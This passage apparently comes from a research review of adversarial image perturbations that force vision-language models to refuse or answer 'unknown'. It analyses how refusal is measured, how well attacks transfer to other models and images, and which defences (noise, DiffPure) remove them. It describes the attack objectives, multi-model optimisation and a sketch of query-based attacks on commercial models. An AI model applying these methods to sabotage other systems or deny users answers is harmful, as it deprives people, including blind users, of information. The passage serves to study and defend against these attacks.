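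A direct test would compare three perturbed copies of the street photograph, optimised for "unknown", "I'm sorry" and "metaphor". If only the "unknown" copy moved questions to the unanswerable side, the model would be doing something more like abstaining. If all three produced similar scores, the model would be treating "unknown" like any other target string. Researchers could test the "I'm sorry" copy by removing the refusal direction and checking whether the model answers again. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) uses a related intervention on abstentions caused by safety instructions. It shifts activations towards or away from a direction computed from Qwen3-VL's replies on VQA v2.

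In such a test, a strong refusal signal in the final layer would reveal little, because just before the first word of an apology that layer has to be in a state that makes the apology likely, whatever caused it. A signal in earlier layers would be better evidence that the image had triggered the model's usual mechanism for refusing. Luo et al. and Shao et al. measured replies rather than these internal directions, so their results can't settle the question.

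Abstention may also have no single mechanism. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research on abstention in language models under three headings: ambiguous questions, gaps in the model's knowledge and conflicts with human values. An image that forces "I do not know" could resemble only one of these cases.

### Which does more harm?

Users can notice a non-answer. Someone who asks whether there is a bus in a clear street photograph and gets "unknown" can tell that something has gone wrong. She can find another copy of the picture, try a different model or look for herself. An apology may discourage her more than "unknown" because it suggests that her question is forbidden, not that the picture is unclear. Shao and colleagues expect frustrated users to think less of the service.

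A wrong answer gives no such warning. Zini and colleagues point out that users may trust altered outputs because the perturbations are hard to see. The danger is greatest when an answer stops people from looking further. A doctor who asks whether a scan shows a fracture will probably send it to a specialist if the model replies "unknown", but may not if it wrongly replies "No". Untargeted attacks such as QAVA can be particularly misleading because they leave many answers correct, so a user who checks one answer and finds it right has little reason to doubt the next.

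For some people, however, retrying is difficult. The VizWiz dataset consists of photographs and questions from blind people, who use such systems to find out what is in front of them. A sighted user can ignore a refusal and look at the picture, but a blind user may need to find someone to help. Taking a new photograph solves the problem only if the altered image was her own, not if it came from a news article or an online shop. A wrong answer can be even worse, because she may have no independent way to check it.

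In an automated pipeline, there may be nobody to notice the non-answer. Its effect then depends on how the operator programmed the system to handle unexpected replies. Suppose a moderation system asks a VLM whether each uploaded image shows a weapon. If the system blocks an image only when the reply is "yes", "unknown" lets the image through, just as a false "no" would. If it publishes an image only when the reply is "no", the altered image goes to a human moderator or stays blocked. An attacker could exploit the second rule by uploading 10,000 altered images, which would take about 83 hours to check at 30 seconds each.

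The operator can at least write a rule that recognises "unknown" or a standard apology and sends the image elsewhere, but no rule can catch a plausible wrong "no" from the reply alone. A recognisable non-answer can still cause harm when time is short, as when a driving system has to decide whether the driver must take over.

The difference also matters to people who use these attacks defensively. Hoscilowicz and Janicki propose placing confusing patches on websites to stop AI agents from operating there, and they count an invented description as a success. But an agent that misreads a page may press the wrong button, whereas one that receives a refusal is more likely to stop. For the owner of a private photograph, the drawback of refusals is that they reveal the picture is protected, which may prompt a snooper to try another model. Wrong answers hide the protection but may add false details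 about the owner to the snooper's records.

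## How is the loss of answers measured?

The same reply can count as a successful attack under one measure and as a failure under another. Suppose a user asks "Can you see a bus in the image?" about the street photograph, and the attacker wants the reply "unknown". The replies below are made up, and the VQA scores assume that all ten people who answered the question for the dataset said "yes".

| Reply | Matches "unknown" exactly | Contains "sorry" or "unfortunately" | VQA score |
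|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | no | no | 1 |
| No | no | no | 0 |
| unknown | yes | no | 0 |
| The answer is uncertain. | no | no | 0 |
| I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request. | no | yes | 0 |
| Sorry, it is partly hidden, but yes. | no | yes | 0 |

Three of the six replies are non-answers: "unknown", "The answer is uncertain" and the apology. None of the three measures identifies exactly these replies.

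### Exact match with the target text

The exact-match rule that Luo and colleagues use for targeted attacks needs no human or machine judge, and anyone repeating the experiment can apply it the same way. But it misses every non-answer worded differently from the target, so it tends to understate how often the user gets no information.

The rule can also count an attack as successful when the model would have produced the target text without it. An uncommon target such as "unknown" reduces this risk. Running the same questions on clean images would measure how often this happens.

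Luo and colleagues count an untargeted attack as a success if it changes the reply at all. This rule is too generous because it would count a caption that changes from "a woman with an umbrella" to "a woman holding an umbrella", although the user has lost nothing.

### Asking another model whether the reply is a refusal

Shao and colleagues varied their refusal sentences, so they needed a more flexible rule. They gave GPT-4 each reply with a definition of refusal and asked for a "yes" or "no". The definition covers replies containing "words like 'sorry', 'I cannot help', or 'unfortunately'". They did not give GPT-4 the picture or the question.

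This judge suits the attack it was written for. Nine of the ten target sentences contain "sorry" and the other contains "unfortunately", and the judge accepts small changes of wording that exact match would reject. It works poorly for abstentions, because "unknown" and "none" contain none of the listed words. GPT-4 might count them under "words like", but the definition makes that unlikely. So a low refusal rate under this prompt doesn't show that a model is still answering.

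*VisionTrap* (2025), which tests VLMs on unanswerable questions without any attack, gives an idea of how much such a word list can miss. It lists six wordings that the model PaliGemma used to decline in a total of 476 replies. Of these, 245 begin with "Sorry". The other 231, which include "The answer is uncertain" (138 replies) and "The answer is not known" (15), contain no word from the GPT-4 prompt. Applied literally, the prompt would find only 51 per cent of these non-answers.

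The list can also produce false alarms. If a user asks the model to read a shop sign and it correctly replies "Sorry, we're closed", the reply contains a listed word. A judge that also received the question could recognise this as an answer. *From Knowing to Abstaining* uses the model Qwen3.6-27B to judge whether a reply answers or abstains. This is closer to what the user cares about than whether the reply contains an apology.

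### Similarity to a target reply

Shereen and colleagues, who attacked document assistants, measure how similar each reply is to the target sentence instead of classifying replies. They turn both into vectors with a text embedding model and average the similarity over all questions, so a reworded refusal still gets a high score. They chose an embedding model that neither the assistant nor the attack used, so the attacker couldn't have fitted the page to the measure.

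However, the score of a failed attack depends on the target. When the target was "I will not reply to you!", pages computed on the wrong models scored −0.01. When the target was a false answer to one question, equally ineffective pages scored 0.46, presumably because the false answer shares its subject and much of its wording with a normal reply. In another experiment, a similarity of 0.46 can mean partial success.

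An average similarity also hides how the replies are distributed. A score of 0.44 could mean that 44 per cent of the replies are the refusal sentence, or that every reply is vaguely like it. Shereen and colleagues also report the similarity to the correct answer, which helps to separate the two cases. With ColPali and InternVL3-2B, the similarity was 0.44 to the refusal and 0.30 to the correct answer. An unaltered page gave about 0.55 on the latter, while replies that were nearly all refusals gave about 0.03. If 44 per cent of the replies were complete refusals and the rest were ordinary, we would expect:

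0.44 × 0.03 + 0.56 × 0.55 = 0.32

This is close to the reported 0.30, so the figures are consistent with a mixture of full refusals and normal replies. Publishing the share of refusals would have made the calculation unnecessary.

### Why accuracy can't distinguish denial from error

The VQA score compares a reply with ten human answers. Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, give the formula:

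Acc = min( number of matching human answers / 3, 1 )

A reply gets 0.3 if it matches one of the ten human answers, 0.6 if it matches two, 0.9 if it matches three, and 1 if it matches four or more. The scorer gets these values by averaging over every set of nine of the ten answers. This scoring allows for questions with several reasonable answers, such as "umbrella" and "parasol".

A reply that matches none of the human answers scores 0, whether it is "a suitcase", "unknown" or an apology. A drop in the score therefore shows that the model gives fewer correct answers, but not whether it is answering wrongly or declining to answer.

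Shao and colleagues compared methods on LLaVA-1.5 and reported both the refusal rate and the accuracy for each. The results here are for general surrogate questions. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of responses that were neither refusals nor correct answers, assuming that no refusal was scored as correct.

| Method | Refusal rate | Accuracy | Neither refused nor correct |
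|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Qi and colleagues, adapted | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, adapted | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| MLLM-Refusal | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The last two attacks leave the model with the same accuracy, but the method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues gives the user a wrong answer almost half the time, while MLLM-Refusal does so for about one question in eleven. Accuracy also does not reflect the effect of better surrogate questions. When the attacker knows the exact question, the Bagdasaryan method's refusal rate rises from 0.51 to 0.65, but accuracy stays at 0.03.

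Shao and colleagues don't state how they scored refusals, but it is fairly safe to assume they counted them as wrong. Accuracy under MLLM-Refusal is only 0.03, so at most 3 of the 88 refusals per 100 questions could have counted as correct. Even if every response scored as correct was a refusal, the last column would rise only to 0.12 for MLLM-Refusal and 0.49 for the Bagdasaryan method.

The word-based judge is a bigger source of doubt, because the last column includes any "unknown" that GPT-4 didn't recognise as a refusal, along with broken or unfinished apologies. The Bagdasaryan method builds its target one token at a time, so it could plausibly produce such fragments. The column is best read as an upper estimate of wrong answers.

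Shao and colleagues conclude from the fall in accuracy that the perturbations alter the model's understanding of the image and lead to inaccurate responses. That is reasonable for the method of Qi and colleagues, which rarely caused refusals, but it doesn't follow for MLLM-Refusal, because a model that understood the image perfectly but declined to answer every question would also have an accuracy of zero.

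### Coverage and risk

Researchers who want models to abstain when they are unsure have already had to separate silence from error. Whitehead and colleagues adapted two measures for visual questions. Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers. Risk is the average error on those questions, leaving out the ones it declined:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = sum of (1 − Acc) over the answered questions / questions answered

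In this set-up, a separate selection function estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and the system abstains if the estimate is below a threshold. The simplest version uses the probability the model assigns to its answer. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should also lower risk, because the system drops its least certain answers first.

Keeping the risk low can require a model to decline most questions. The best models that Whitehead and colleagues tested had an accuracy above 70 per cent on VQA v2, but could answer less than 7.5 per cent of the questions if the risk had to stay at 1 per cent. Training a separate network to predict whether an answer was correct raised coverage for one model from 6.8 to 15.6 per cent. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports the same trade-off on 300 questions about videos. With no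 threshold, the system answered 98.7 per cent of them at a risk of 23.6 per cent. With the strictest threshold shown, it answered 17.3 per cent at a risk of 1.9 per cent, or one error in 52 answers.

For the four rows above, coverage is 1 minus the refusal rate, and risk is the last column divided by coverage:

| Method | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Qi and colleagues, adapted | 0.98 | 0.51 |
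| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, adapted | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| MLLM-Refusal | 0.12 | 0.75 |

Under MLLM-Refusal, the model answers only 12 per cent of questions, and three quarters of those answers are wrong. A model that had only become more cautious ought to be right about nearly all the questions it answered, so the attack also damages most of the answers the model still gives. However, the error rate is based on only about 12 questions out of 100.

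Anyone who applies these measures to an attack has to decide from the reply itself whether the model abstained. A forced "unknown" can have a probability close to 1, so a selection function that relies on the model's confidence would accept it as an answer, and measured coverage wouldn't fall. Even without an attack, a confidence threshold chosen for a certain level of risk doesn't carry over to data of a different kind, as *Improving Selective Visual Question Answering by Learning from Your Peers* (2023) notes.

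### Effective reliability

Two numbers are awkward for ranking, so Whitehead and colleagues combined them into a score called effective reliability, Φ. For each question:

- if the model answers and the answer is at least partly correct, the score is Acc;
- if the model answers and the answer is entirely wrong, the score is −c;
- if the model abstains, the score is 0.

The penalty c sets how heavily a wrong answer counts against the model, and Whitehead and colleagues used values of 1, 10 and 100. The model's overall score is the average over all questions. A model that abstains exactly when it would have been wrong has a score equal to its accuracy, which is the highest score it can get.

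If every answer counts as either fully right or fully wrong, Φ for each of the four rows is the accuracy minus c times the fraction of wrong answers. With no attack and c = 1, Φ is 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84.

| Method | Φ with a penalty of 1 | Φ with a penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| Qi and colleagues, adapted | −0.02 | −4.52 |
| MLLM-Refusal | −0.06 | −0.87 |
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues, adapted | −0.43 | −4.57 |

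With a penalty of 1, the two attacks that had the same accuracy now have very different scores, as they should. Qi and MLLM-Refusal have surprisingly close scores. Qi leaves about half the answers correct and half wrong, which cancel out, while MLLM-Refusal removes nearly all the answers, which counts as zero. The gap of 0.04 between them is too small to mean anything with 100 image-question pairs, and their order reverses once the penalty exceeds about 1.1. With a penalty of 10, MLLM-Refusal is clearly the least harmful of the three attacks.

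That ranking makes sense for a user who would be badly hurt by a false answer, such as a blind person asking about a medicine label, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the attack worked. A perfect refusal image, which blocks every question, would score 0, higher than all three attacks in the table. If the penalty were above 11.5, it would even score higher than the unattacked model, because that model's few errors would outweigh its many correct answers.

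Whitehead and colleagues designed the score for models that choose to abstain, so it doesn't penalize a non-answer. But an attack makes a model decline questions it could have answered. With a penalty of 1, counting every forced refusal as a wrong answer would lower MLLM-Refusal's score from −0.06 to −0.94, level with the Bagdasaryan method. The score is useful for comparing the harm done by wrong answers, but coverage is also needed to show how many answers were lost.

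### When a non-answer is the right answer

Some questions can't be answered from the picture. If a street photograph doesn't show the front of the bus, "unknown" is the correct reply to "What number is the bus?" A model that an attack forces to reply "unknown" every time will still get these questions right.

VizWiz, the dataset of blind people's photographs and questions, includes many unanswerable ones. Zhang and colleagues tested QAVA, their wrong-answer attack, on 8,000 VizWiz pairs with one question per image:

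| | Overall | Yes/no | Number | Other | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 33.08 | 81.74 | 28.10 | 39.14 | 10.99 |
| End-to-end attack on the known question | 10.48 | 63.71 | 8.25 | 8.44 | 6.93 |
| QAVA | 10.69 | 59.04 | 7.78 | 9.54 | 5.85 |

The model was already poor at recognising unanswerable questions, and QAVA made it worse. We would expect this from an attack that disturbs the picture's content but is not designed to make the model decline to answer.

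An attack that forced the word "unanswerable" would push the last column close to 100 and the other three close to zero. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, but their table allows an estimate of the overall score. The three rows are consistent only if roughly 27 per cent of the questions are unanswerable, so a model that always replied "unanswerable" would score about 27 overall, not far below the 33 for clean images and well above the 11 under QAVA. The overall score alone would suggest that the attack had done little harm, although the user could no longer learn anything from any picture. The score also depends on the exact word. If the attacker forced "unknown" and the scorer accepted only "unanswerable", the overall score would fall to nearly zero for the same loss of information.

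Benchmarks that test abstention can be misread in a similar way. *From Knowing to Abstaining* reports abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declines, and an F1 score, which combines this recall with the share of abstentions that were justified. Half of its test questions are unanswerable. If an attack made a model answer "unknown" to every question, the model would have a recall of 100 per cent and an F1 of 67 per cent. When asked the questions directly, the study's eight open models averaged an F1 of 19.4 per cent and its three closed models 27.6 per cent, so the attacked model would appear to be far better at abstaining. Only answerable recall, the share of answerable questions that a model attempts, would reveal the attack, by falling from almost 100 per cent to zero.

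MM-UPD, a multiple-choice benchmark, avoids the problem by pairing questions. In one of its three parts, the two versions of a question are the same except that the second leaves out the correct option. For the woman in the photograph, the first version might offer "umbrella", "suitcase" and "phone", and the second only "suitcase" and "phone". *Dr. No* (2026) explains that a pair counts towards "dual accuracy" only if the model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the other. Models that always answer or never answer therefore score zero.

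These benchmarks would still need to be adapted. Many of them, including MM-UPD, give the model an explicit hint that it can abstain. The wording of the questions can also reveal which ones are unanswerable. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, a small classifier that never saw the images identified the unanswerable questions in MM-UPD with 90 per cent accuracy. A model could abstain correctly on such questions from their wording alone, so they are a poor test of how changing an image affects the model. The study's own benchmark uses unedited photographs, and the same kind of classifier does no better than chance on it.

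### Does the attack work whatever the question?

The claim that an image makes a model decline "every question" is about one image and many questions. The usual refusal rate averages over image-question pairs, so it can be high even when an image almost never makes the model decline some particular question.

If the outcome of each question were independent of the others, MLLM-Refusal's rate of 0.88 would give this chance of ten refusals in a row:

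0.88¹⁰ = 0.28

A snooper who asked ten questions about a protected photograph would then get at least one reply 72 per cent of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of blocking all ten, the owner would need the model to refuse each question about 99 per cent of the time.

The outcomes are probably not independent, so the average refusal rate of 88 per cent doesn't determine the chance of ten refusals. That chance would be 0.88 if 88 per cent of the images blocked every question and the rest blocked none, but zero if every image let one or two questions through.

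Shao and colleagues asked each question three times. This shows whether the model's reply varies by chance, but not whether the same image also blocks other questions. Luo and colleagues tested many prompts on each image, but they published only averages.

A researcher could easily measure the rate per image by asking, say, 50 questions about each perturbed image and reporting the share of images for which the model declined them all, along with the share for which it declined at least 45. The set that Zhang and colleagues used for QAVA would be suitable because it has 50 questions per image. VQA v2 contains only 50 images with that many questions, and more than 18,000 of its images have just three, so a larger test would need newly written questions.

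The rate that matters depends on the attacker's aim. A high average refusal rate may be enough for a saboteur who wants to annoy the users of a service, but the owner of a private photograph may be harmed by a single reply that gives away the address.

### How precise are the figures?

A refusal rate of 0.88 from 100 pairs has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.93. Over that range, the chance that a model refuses all of ten independent questions is between about 0.11 and 0.48. Asking each question three times doesn't narrow the interval much, because the replies to one pair are likely to be similar. In an experiment with several models, Shao and colleagues used only ten pairs to save computing time. With ten pairs, a refusal rate of 0.80 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.49 to 0.94.

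A measured refusal rate of zero is also uncertain. LLaVA-1.5 refused none of the questions about the 100 clean VQA v2 pairs, but its true refusal rate could still be as high as 0.03 or 0.04. That would hardly affect a result of 0.88, but it is larger than the 0.02 that Shao and colleagues found for the adapted jailbreak method, so those few refusals may have had nothing to do with the attack.

Luo and colleagues report a different kind of uncertainty, the spread over three runs. For CroPA with the target "unknown", the overall success rate was 0.74 with a standard deviation of about 0.007, so repeating the experiment changes the result very little. This spread doesn't measure how much the result would change with other photographs, which a reader needs to know before applying the result to a new photograph.

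### What a sound report should contain

A reader needs the following to judge whether an image really takes answers away:

- **Results on clean images.** The refusal and abstention rates for the same models and questions without a perturbation, and preferably also with random noise of the same size. This matters most for sensitive questions, such as those about the CelebA faces.
- **Three outcomes for each question.** Correct answers, wrong answers and non-answers, before and after the attack. The most direct measure of lost answers is the share of questions answered correctly on the clean image that get a non-answer on the perturbed one.
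- **Separate figures for answerable and unanswerable questions**, and for different types of request, since captions and yes/no questions can give very different results.
- **The rule for recognising a non-answer**, with the full judge prompt and a sample of verdicts checked by people.
- **Results per image**, from many varied questions about each one.
- **The number of images and questions**, with confidence intervals that treat the questions about one image as a group.

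Shao and colleagues come closest on the first two points among the studies of forced non-answers discussed here. They report each method's refusal rate and accuracy beside a clean baseline, but only for LLaVA-1.5 on VQA v2.

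## Does the effect carry over to other models and other images?

An "unknown" image made from the street photograph could transfer in three ways. It may work on questions outside the surrogate set, its perturbation may work on a second photograph, or the image may work on a model the attacker never optimised against. CroPA and MLLM-Refusal were designed for the first kind of transfer, and the success rates given so far mostly measure it. The results for the other two are weak.

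### Adding the same change to another photograph

An attacker can add the perturbation computed for the street photograph to a picture of a beach. If the model then replied "unknown" to questions about the beach too, one optimisation could be enough for many images. Luo and colleagues tested CroPA on new photographs and new prompts together, and the success rates were all close to zero.

They suggest computing one perturbation over many photographs instead, as other researchers had done for image classifiers in 2017:

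min over δ of Σⱼ Σᵢ L( f(xⱼ + δ, qᵢ), T )

Each xⱼ is a different photograph, and δ is the same for all of them. Luo and colleagues expected that an attacker could simply add this technique to CroPA. Mittal and colleagues tried it and concluded that the original paper had been too optimistic. They then mixed photographs during the optimisation so that the perturbation would depend less on any one photograph. One method, SCMix, blends two crops of a photograph and adds a faint second photograph. The other, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one photograph into another.

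| Shared perturbation | General questions | Image-specific questions | Classification | Captioning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CroPA | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| CroPA with SCMix | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| CroPA with CutMix | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

These rates are untargeted, so they don't show that a shared perturbation can force "unknown" on many photographs. They are probably also too high, because Mittal and colleagues report the best result from any point in the optimisation. The classification and captioning rates are all multiples of 0.05, so they could come from as few as 20 trials.

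Mittal and colleagues think CroPA makes the perturbation depend on fine details of the photograph it starts from. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the improvement from mixing, but they didn't test it separately.

### Giving the image to another model

Luo and colleagues also computed "unknown" images on one model and tested them on another. Between models with very different designs, the success rate was again near zero. The best pair was BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, where the text of the paper gives a rate of around 10 per cent. The detailed figures for CroPA are a little lower:

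| Computed on | Tested on | General questions | Image-specific questions | Classification | Captioning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The attack ought to transfer more easily between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, because InstructBLIP builds on BLIP-2 and has the same general design. The main difference is the language model, which is OPT-2.7B in this version of BLIP-2 and Vicuna-7B in InstructBLIP. Even so, the transferred images almost never produced the answer "unknown".

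The images worked slightly better on classification prompts, possibly because "unknown" is a natural one-word label for a picture that a model can't classify. A damaged picture might therefore produce that reply without the attacker really controlling it. The paper doesn't report how often clean images produce "unknown", which would settle this.

Refusals also transfer poorly between models. In 2024, Shao and colleagues computed images on one of their four models and tested them on the other three, and the refusal rates were near zero. Qwen-VL-Chat refused slightly more often than the others. When the images were computed on LLaVA-1.5 and the questions were unrelated to the picture, it refused 8 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. There is no refusal rate for Qwen-VL-Chat on clean images, so the perturbation may not have caused all of those refusals.

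Shao and colleagues count the near-zero rates as a success, because their imagined attacker wants only a rival's model to refuse. For the owner of a photograph, the same result is a serious weakness, because a snooper who gets a refusal from LLaVA-1.5 could try MiniGPT-4.

### What the reproducibility study adds

Mittal and colleagues did not repeat the targeted test between models. They reprint the original figures and report untargeted results of their own, for ordinary CroPA and for the version that also steers the encoder's value vectors:

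| Computed on | Tested on | CroPA | CroPA with value vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| BLIP-2 | LLaVA | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| BLIP-2 | OpenFlamingo | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| InstructBLIP | BLIP-2 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| InstructBLIP | LLaVA | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| InstructBLIP | OpenFlamingo | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| OpenFlamingo | BLIP-2 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| OpenFlamingo | InstructBLIP | 0.03 | 0.09 |
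| OpenFlamingo | LLaVA | 0.04 | 0.10 |

They say that an attack succeeds here if the model fails to give the correct output. That can't be literally right, because a rate of 0.03 for InstructBLIP would mean that it was correct 97 per cent of the time, and its VQA score on clean images was only 78 in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Perhaps they counted only replies that changed. The differences between rows may still be informative, but the rates themselves are hard to interpret.

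Mittal and colleagues expected transfer to depend on whether two models have the same or a similar vision encoder, and they say the results confirm this. The first row fits, but the second doesn't, because LLaVA has a different design from BLIP-2 and still gave a rate of 0.53 with the improved attack. The direction of transfer also matters, since CroPA images computed on BLIP-2 succeeded 14 per cent of the time on OpenFlamingo, while those computed on OpenFlamingo succeeded only 3 per cent of the time on BLIP-2. Similarity can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. BLIP-2 may be a better model to compute images on, or OpenFlamingo may be easier to disturb.

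The study's figures are evidence against its further conclusion that an image that works on more prompts must work on fewer models. CroPA beats Multi-P on new prompts and on all nine pairs of models, and adding the value vectors improves both kinds of transfer again. An image can evidently become better at handling new prompts without becoming worse on other models, though it may still be too weak on those models to be useful.

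### Optimising against several models at once

If an image works only on the models used to compute it, the attacker can try using more of them. Shao and colleagues did this by adding up the loss over a set of models as well as over the surrogate questions:

min over δ of Σ_M Σᵢ L( M(x + δ, qᵢ), R )

An attacker who targets several models at once has to keep them all in graphics memory and find one perturbation, within the same budget, that makes each of them give the refusal sentence. The optimisation also takes longer. Shao and colleagues allowed up to 2,500 iterations for two models and 4,500 for three or four.

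They started with LLaVA-1.5 and added the other models in random order. With three models in the set, the refusal rates were:

| Model | Part of the optimisation? | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | yes | 0.90 |
| MiniGPT-4 | yes | 0.80 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | yes | 0.80 |
| InstructBLIP | no | 0.00 |

One image can therefore make three quite different models refuse. But optimising against those three did not produce an image that also worked on the fourth, InstructBLIP. With only ten image-question pairs, the true refusal rate on InstructBLIP could be as high as about 0.28, which would still be far below the rates on the other three.

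Shao and colleagues (2026) present the same joint test and the same three high rates as evidence that an owner can protect a photograph against several models. They call a perturbation "universal" if it works on several chosen models, but the owner still has to compute a new one for every photograph. They left the two newest models, Phi-4-multimodal and Qwen2.5-VL, out of the joint test because those models need different software and image sizes, so it is unclear whether one image could work on both older and newer models.

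Different image sizes may also make the attack less effective outside the laboratory. In the joint test, every model received images of 224 by 224 pixels. Services that resize a downloaded photograph in different ways would each give their models a slightly different perturbation. An attacker could allow for this in the optimisation, but the same small pixel changes would then also have to work after each kind of resizing.

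Mittal and colleagues also wanted to compute CroPA images on several models together, but they didn't have enough graphics memory.

### Why a fixed sentence should transfer worse than a wrong answer

A perturbation works by adding up a very large number of tiny pushes. For a small change, the effect on the loss is roughly:

change in loss ≈ −ε Σₖ sign(gₖ) · g′ₖ

Here gₖ is the gradient for one colour value on the original model, and g′ₖ is its gradient on the new model. That colour value helps the attack if the two gradients have the same sign and hinders it if they have opposite signs. If all the values matter equally and the signs agree for 60 per cent of them, the other 40 per cent cancel most of the benefit, leaving a fifth of the original effect. If the signs agree only half the time, as they would by chance, no effect is left. The same reasoning applies when the attacker moves a perturbation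 to a new photograph. Mittal and colleagues cite earlier research that identifies misaligned gradients as a key limit on transfer.

A fifth of the effect may be enough to cause a wrong answer but far too little to make the model produce a particular sentence. The table shows a made-up example for the question "Can you see a bus in the image?", with the strength of a push given in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

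| | Probability before | Push | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unknown" on the original model | 0.0001 | +11.4 | 0.90 |
| "unknown" on another model | 0.0001 | +2.3 | 0.001 |
| "Yes" on another model, if the push works against it | 0.88 | −2.3 | 0.43 |

On the second model, "unknown" becomes ten times more likely but still hardly ever appears. A change of the same size against "Yes" is enough to make "No" the more likely reply. This example is simpler than real models, but it shows why a low refusal rate doesn't prove that a perturbation has no effect. A researcher could test for an effect by measuring the probability of the refusal sentence on the second model, as well as counting refusals.

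The published results fit this account. Luo and colleagues transferred images between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP and forced the answer "unknown" 8 per cent of the time. Mittal and colleagues report an untargeted success rate of 51 per cent for the same pair, direction and perturbation budget. The size of the gap is only a rough guide, because the two groups computed their images separately and the 51 per cent figure has the problems described above.

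QAVA, the attack by Zhang and colleagues that disrupts the Q-Former's output, supports the same conclusion. It has no target sentence, and it transfers well between models that share a vision encoder and the same type of alignment module. It is weaker on LLaVA, which has no Q-Former, but it still lowered LLaVA's VQA score from 78.32 to between about 64 and 69. Refusal images computed on other models had almost no visible effect on LLaVA.

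It is less certain why the gradients differ so much between models. Shao and colleagues point to the alignment modules, which differ from model to model. Vectors that lead one language model to apologise may have no such effect on another. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but their results show that sharing a vision encoder or a language model isn't enough for refusals to carry over. They didn't transfer between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which have the same vision encoder, or between LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, for which the paper lists the same language model, Llama-2. However, the models in each pair differ in another part besides the alignment module, so the module may not be the only cause. A cleaner test would train two models that differ only in the alignment module.

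Mittal and colleagues offer another explanation. They say LLaVA and OpenFlamingo bring in visual information late, so its influence fades as the reply gets longer, while BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP combine image and text early and deeply. They infer that the second type is easier to force into producing a chosen text. The refusal results with full access don't support this, because LLaVA-1.5 refused 90 per cent of questions and InstructBLIP only 81 per cent. Fading also can't explain much about the reply "unknown", because it is only one word long.

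### Is there any evidence for commercial models?

The main studies of forced non-answers tested only open models, and the table collects their results. For the first two models, the full-access rates measure how often the model gave the target answer "unknown". For the rest, they measure how often the model refused, using general surrogate questions.

| Model | Rate with full access | Rate for images computed on another model |
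|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 0.74 | near 0 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.86 | 0.06 from InstructBLIP |
| InstructBLIP | 0.81 | near 0 for refusals, 0.08 for "unknown" from BLIP-2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.90 | near 0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.93 | near 0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.87 | near 0, with 0.08 in one test |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 0.83 | left out of the joint test |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.82 | left out of the joint test |

These studies used GPT-4 only to write questions and judge replies. Shao and colleagues say in their 2026 paper that closed models are outside its scope and that attacking them would require fundamentally different techniques, such as training a substitute model or optimising the image through queries. Because none of the studies tested whether an image can force a fixed non-answer from a current commercial model, they provide no evidence that it is possible or impossible.

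Luo and colleagues left the query-based route to future work. In its simplest form, an attacker would estimate each gradient by changing every colour value of a 224-by-224 image in turn. That would take about 150,000 queries per gradient, or 150 million for a thousand updates. Attackers can cut this number sharply by changing many values at once. But if a service returns only text, they can't see whether the probability of "unknown" has risen from 0.0001 to 0.001, because the reply stays the same. They would need another way to tell whether the image was improving.

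The closest result on commercial models comes from the Adversarial Confusion Attack of Hoscilowicz and Janicki (2025), which has a different aim. They report that images computed on a small set of open models also disrupt proprietary ones, including GPT-5.1. The main experiment used one web-page screenshot and one prompt, so it provides little evidence about ordinary photographs or users who ask many different questions.

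The attack also has no target text, so an attacker couldn't rely on it to produce "unknown" every time. A commercial model might occasionally reply that it can't see the image, as an open model did.

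## Can the effect be removed, and can it protect private photographs?

An operator whose model has begun to refuse harmless questions can clean the images before the model processes them, or retrain the model. In 2024, Shao and colleagues tried both on LLaVA-1.5 with VQA v2. They measured accuracy on unaltered images, so their results show how much each countermeasure worsens the model's answers for ordinary users.

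| Countermeasure | Refusal rate on altered images | Accuracy on clean images | Added inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88–0.94 | 0.92 | – |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.02 | near 0 | about 0.80 | not reported |
| DiffPure, one step | below 0.20 | 0.82 | 7.95% |
| DiffPure, two steps | near 0 | 0.78 | 13.07% |
| Fine-tuning on altered images, three epochs | about 0.60 | much lower | – |

The operator applies Gaussian noise by adding a small random number to every colour value, with σ setting the typical size. A σ of 0.02 on the usual 0 to 1 scale is about 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, so the noise is typically smaller than the attacker's changes of up to 8. DiffPure also adds noise, then rebuilds a clean picture with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images.

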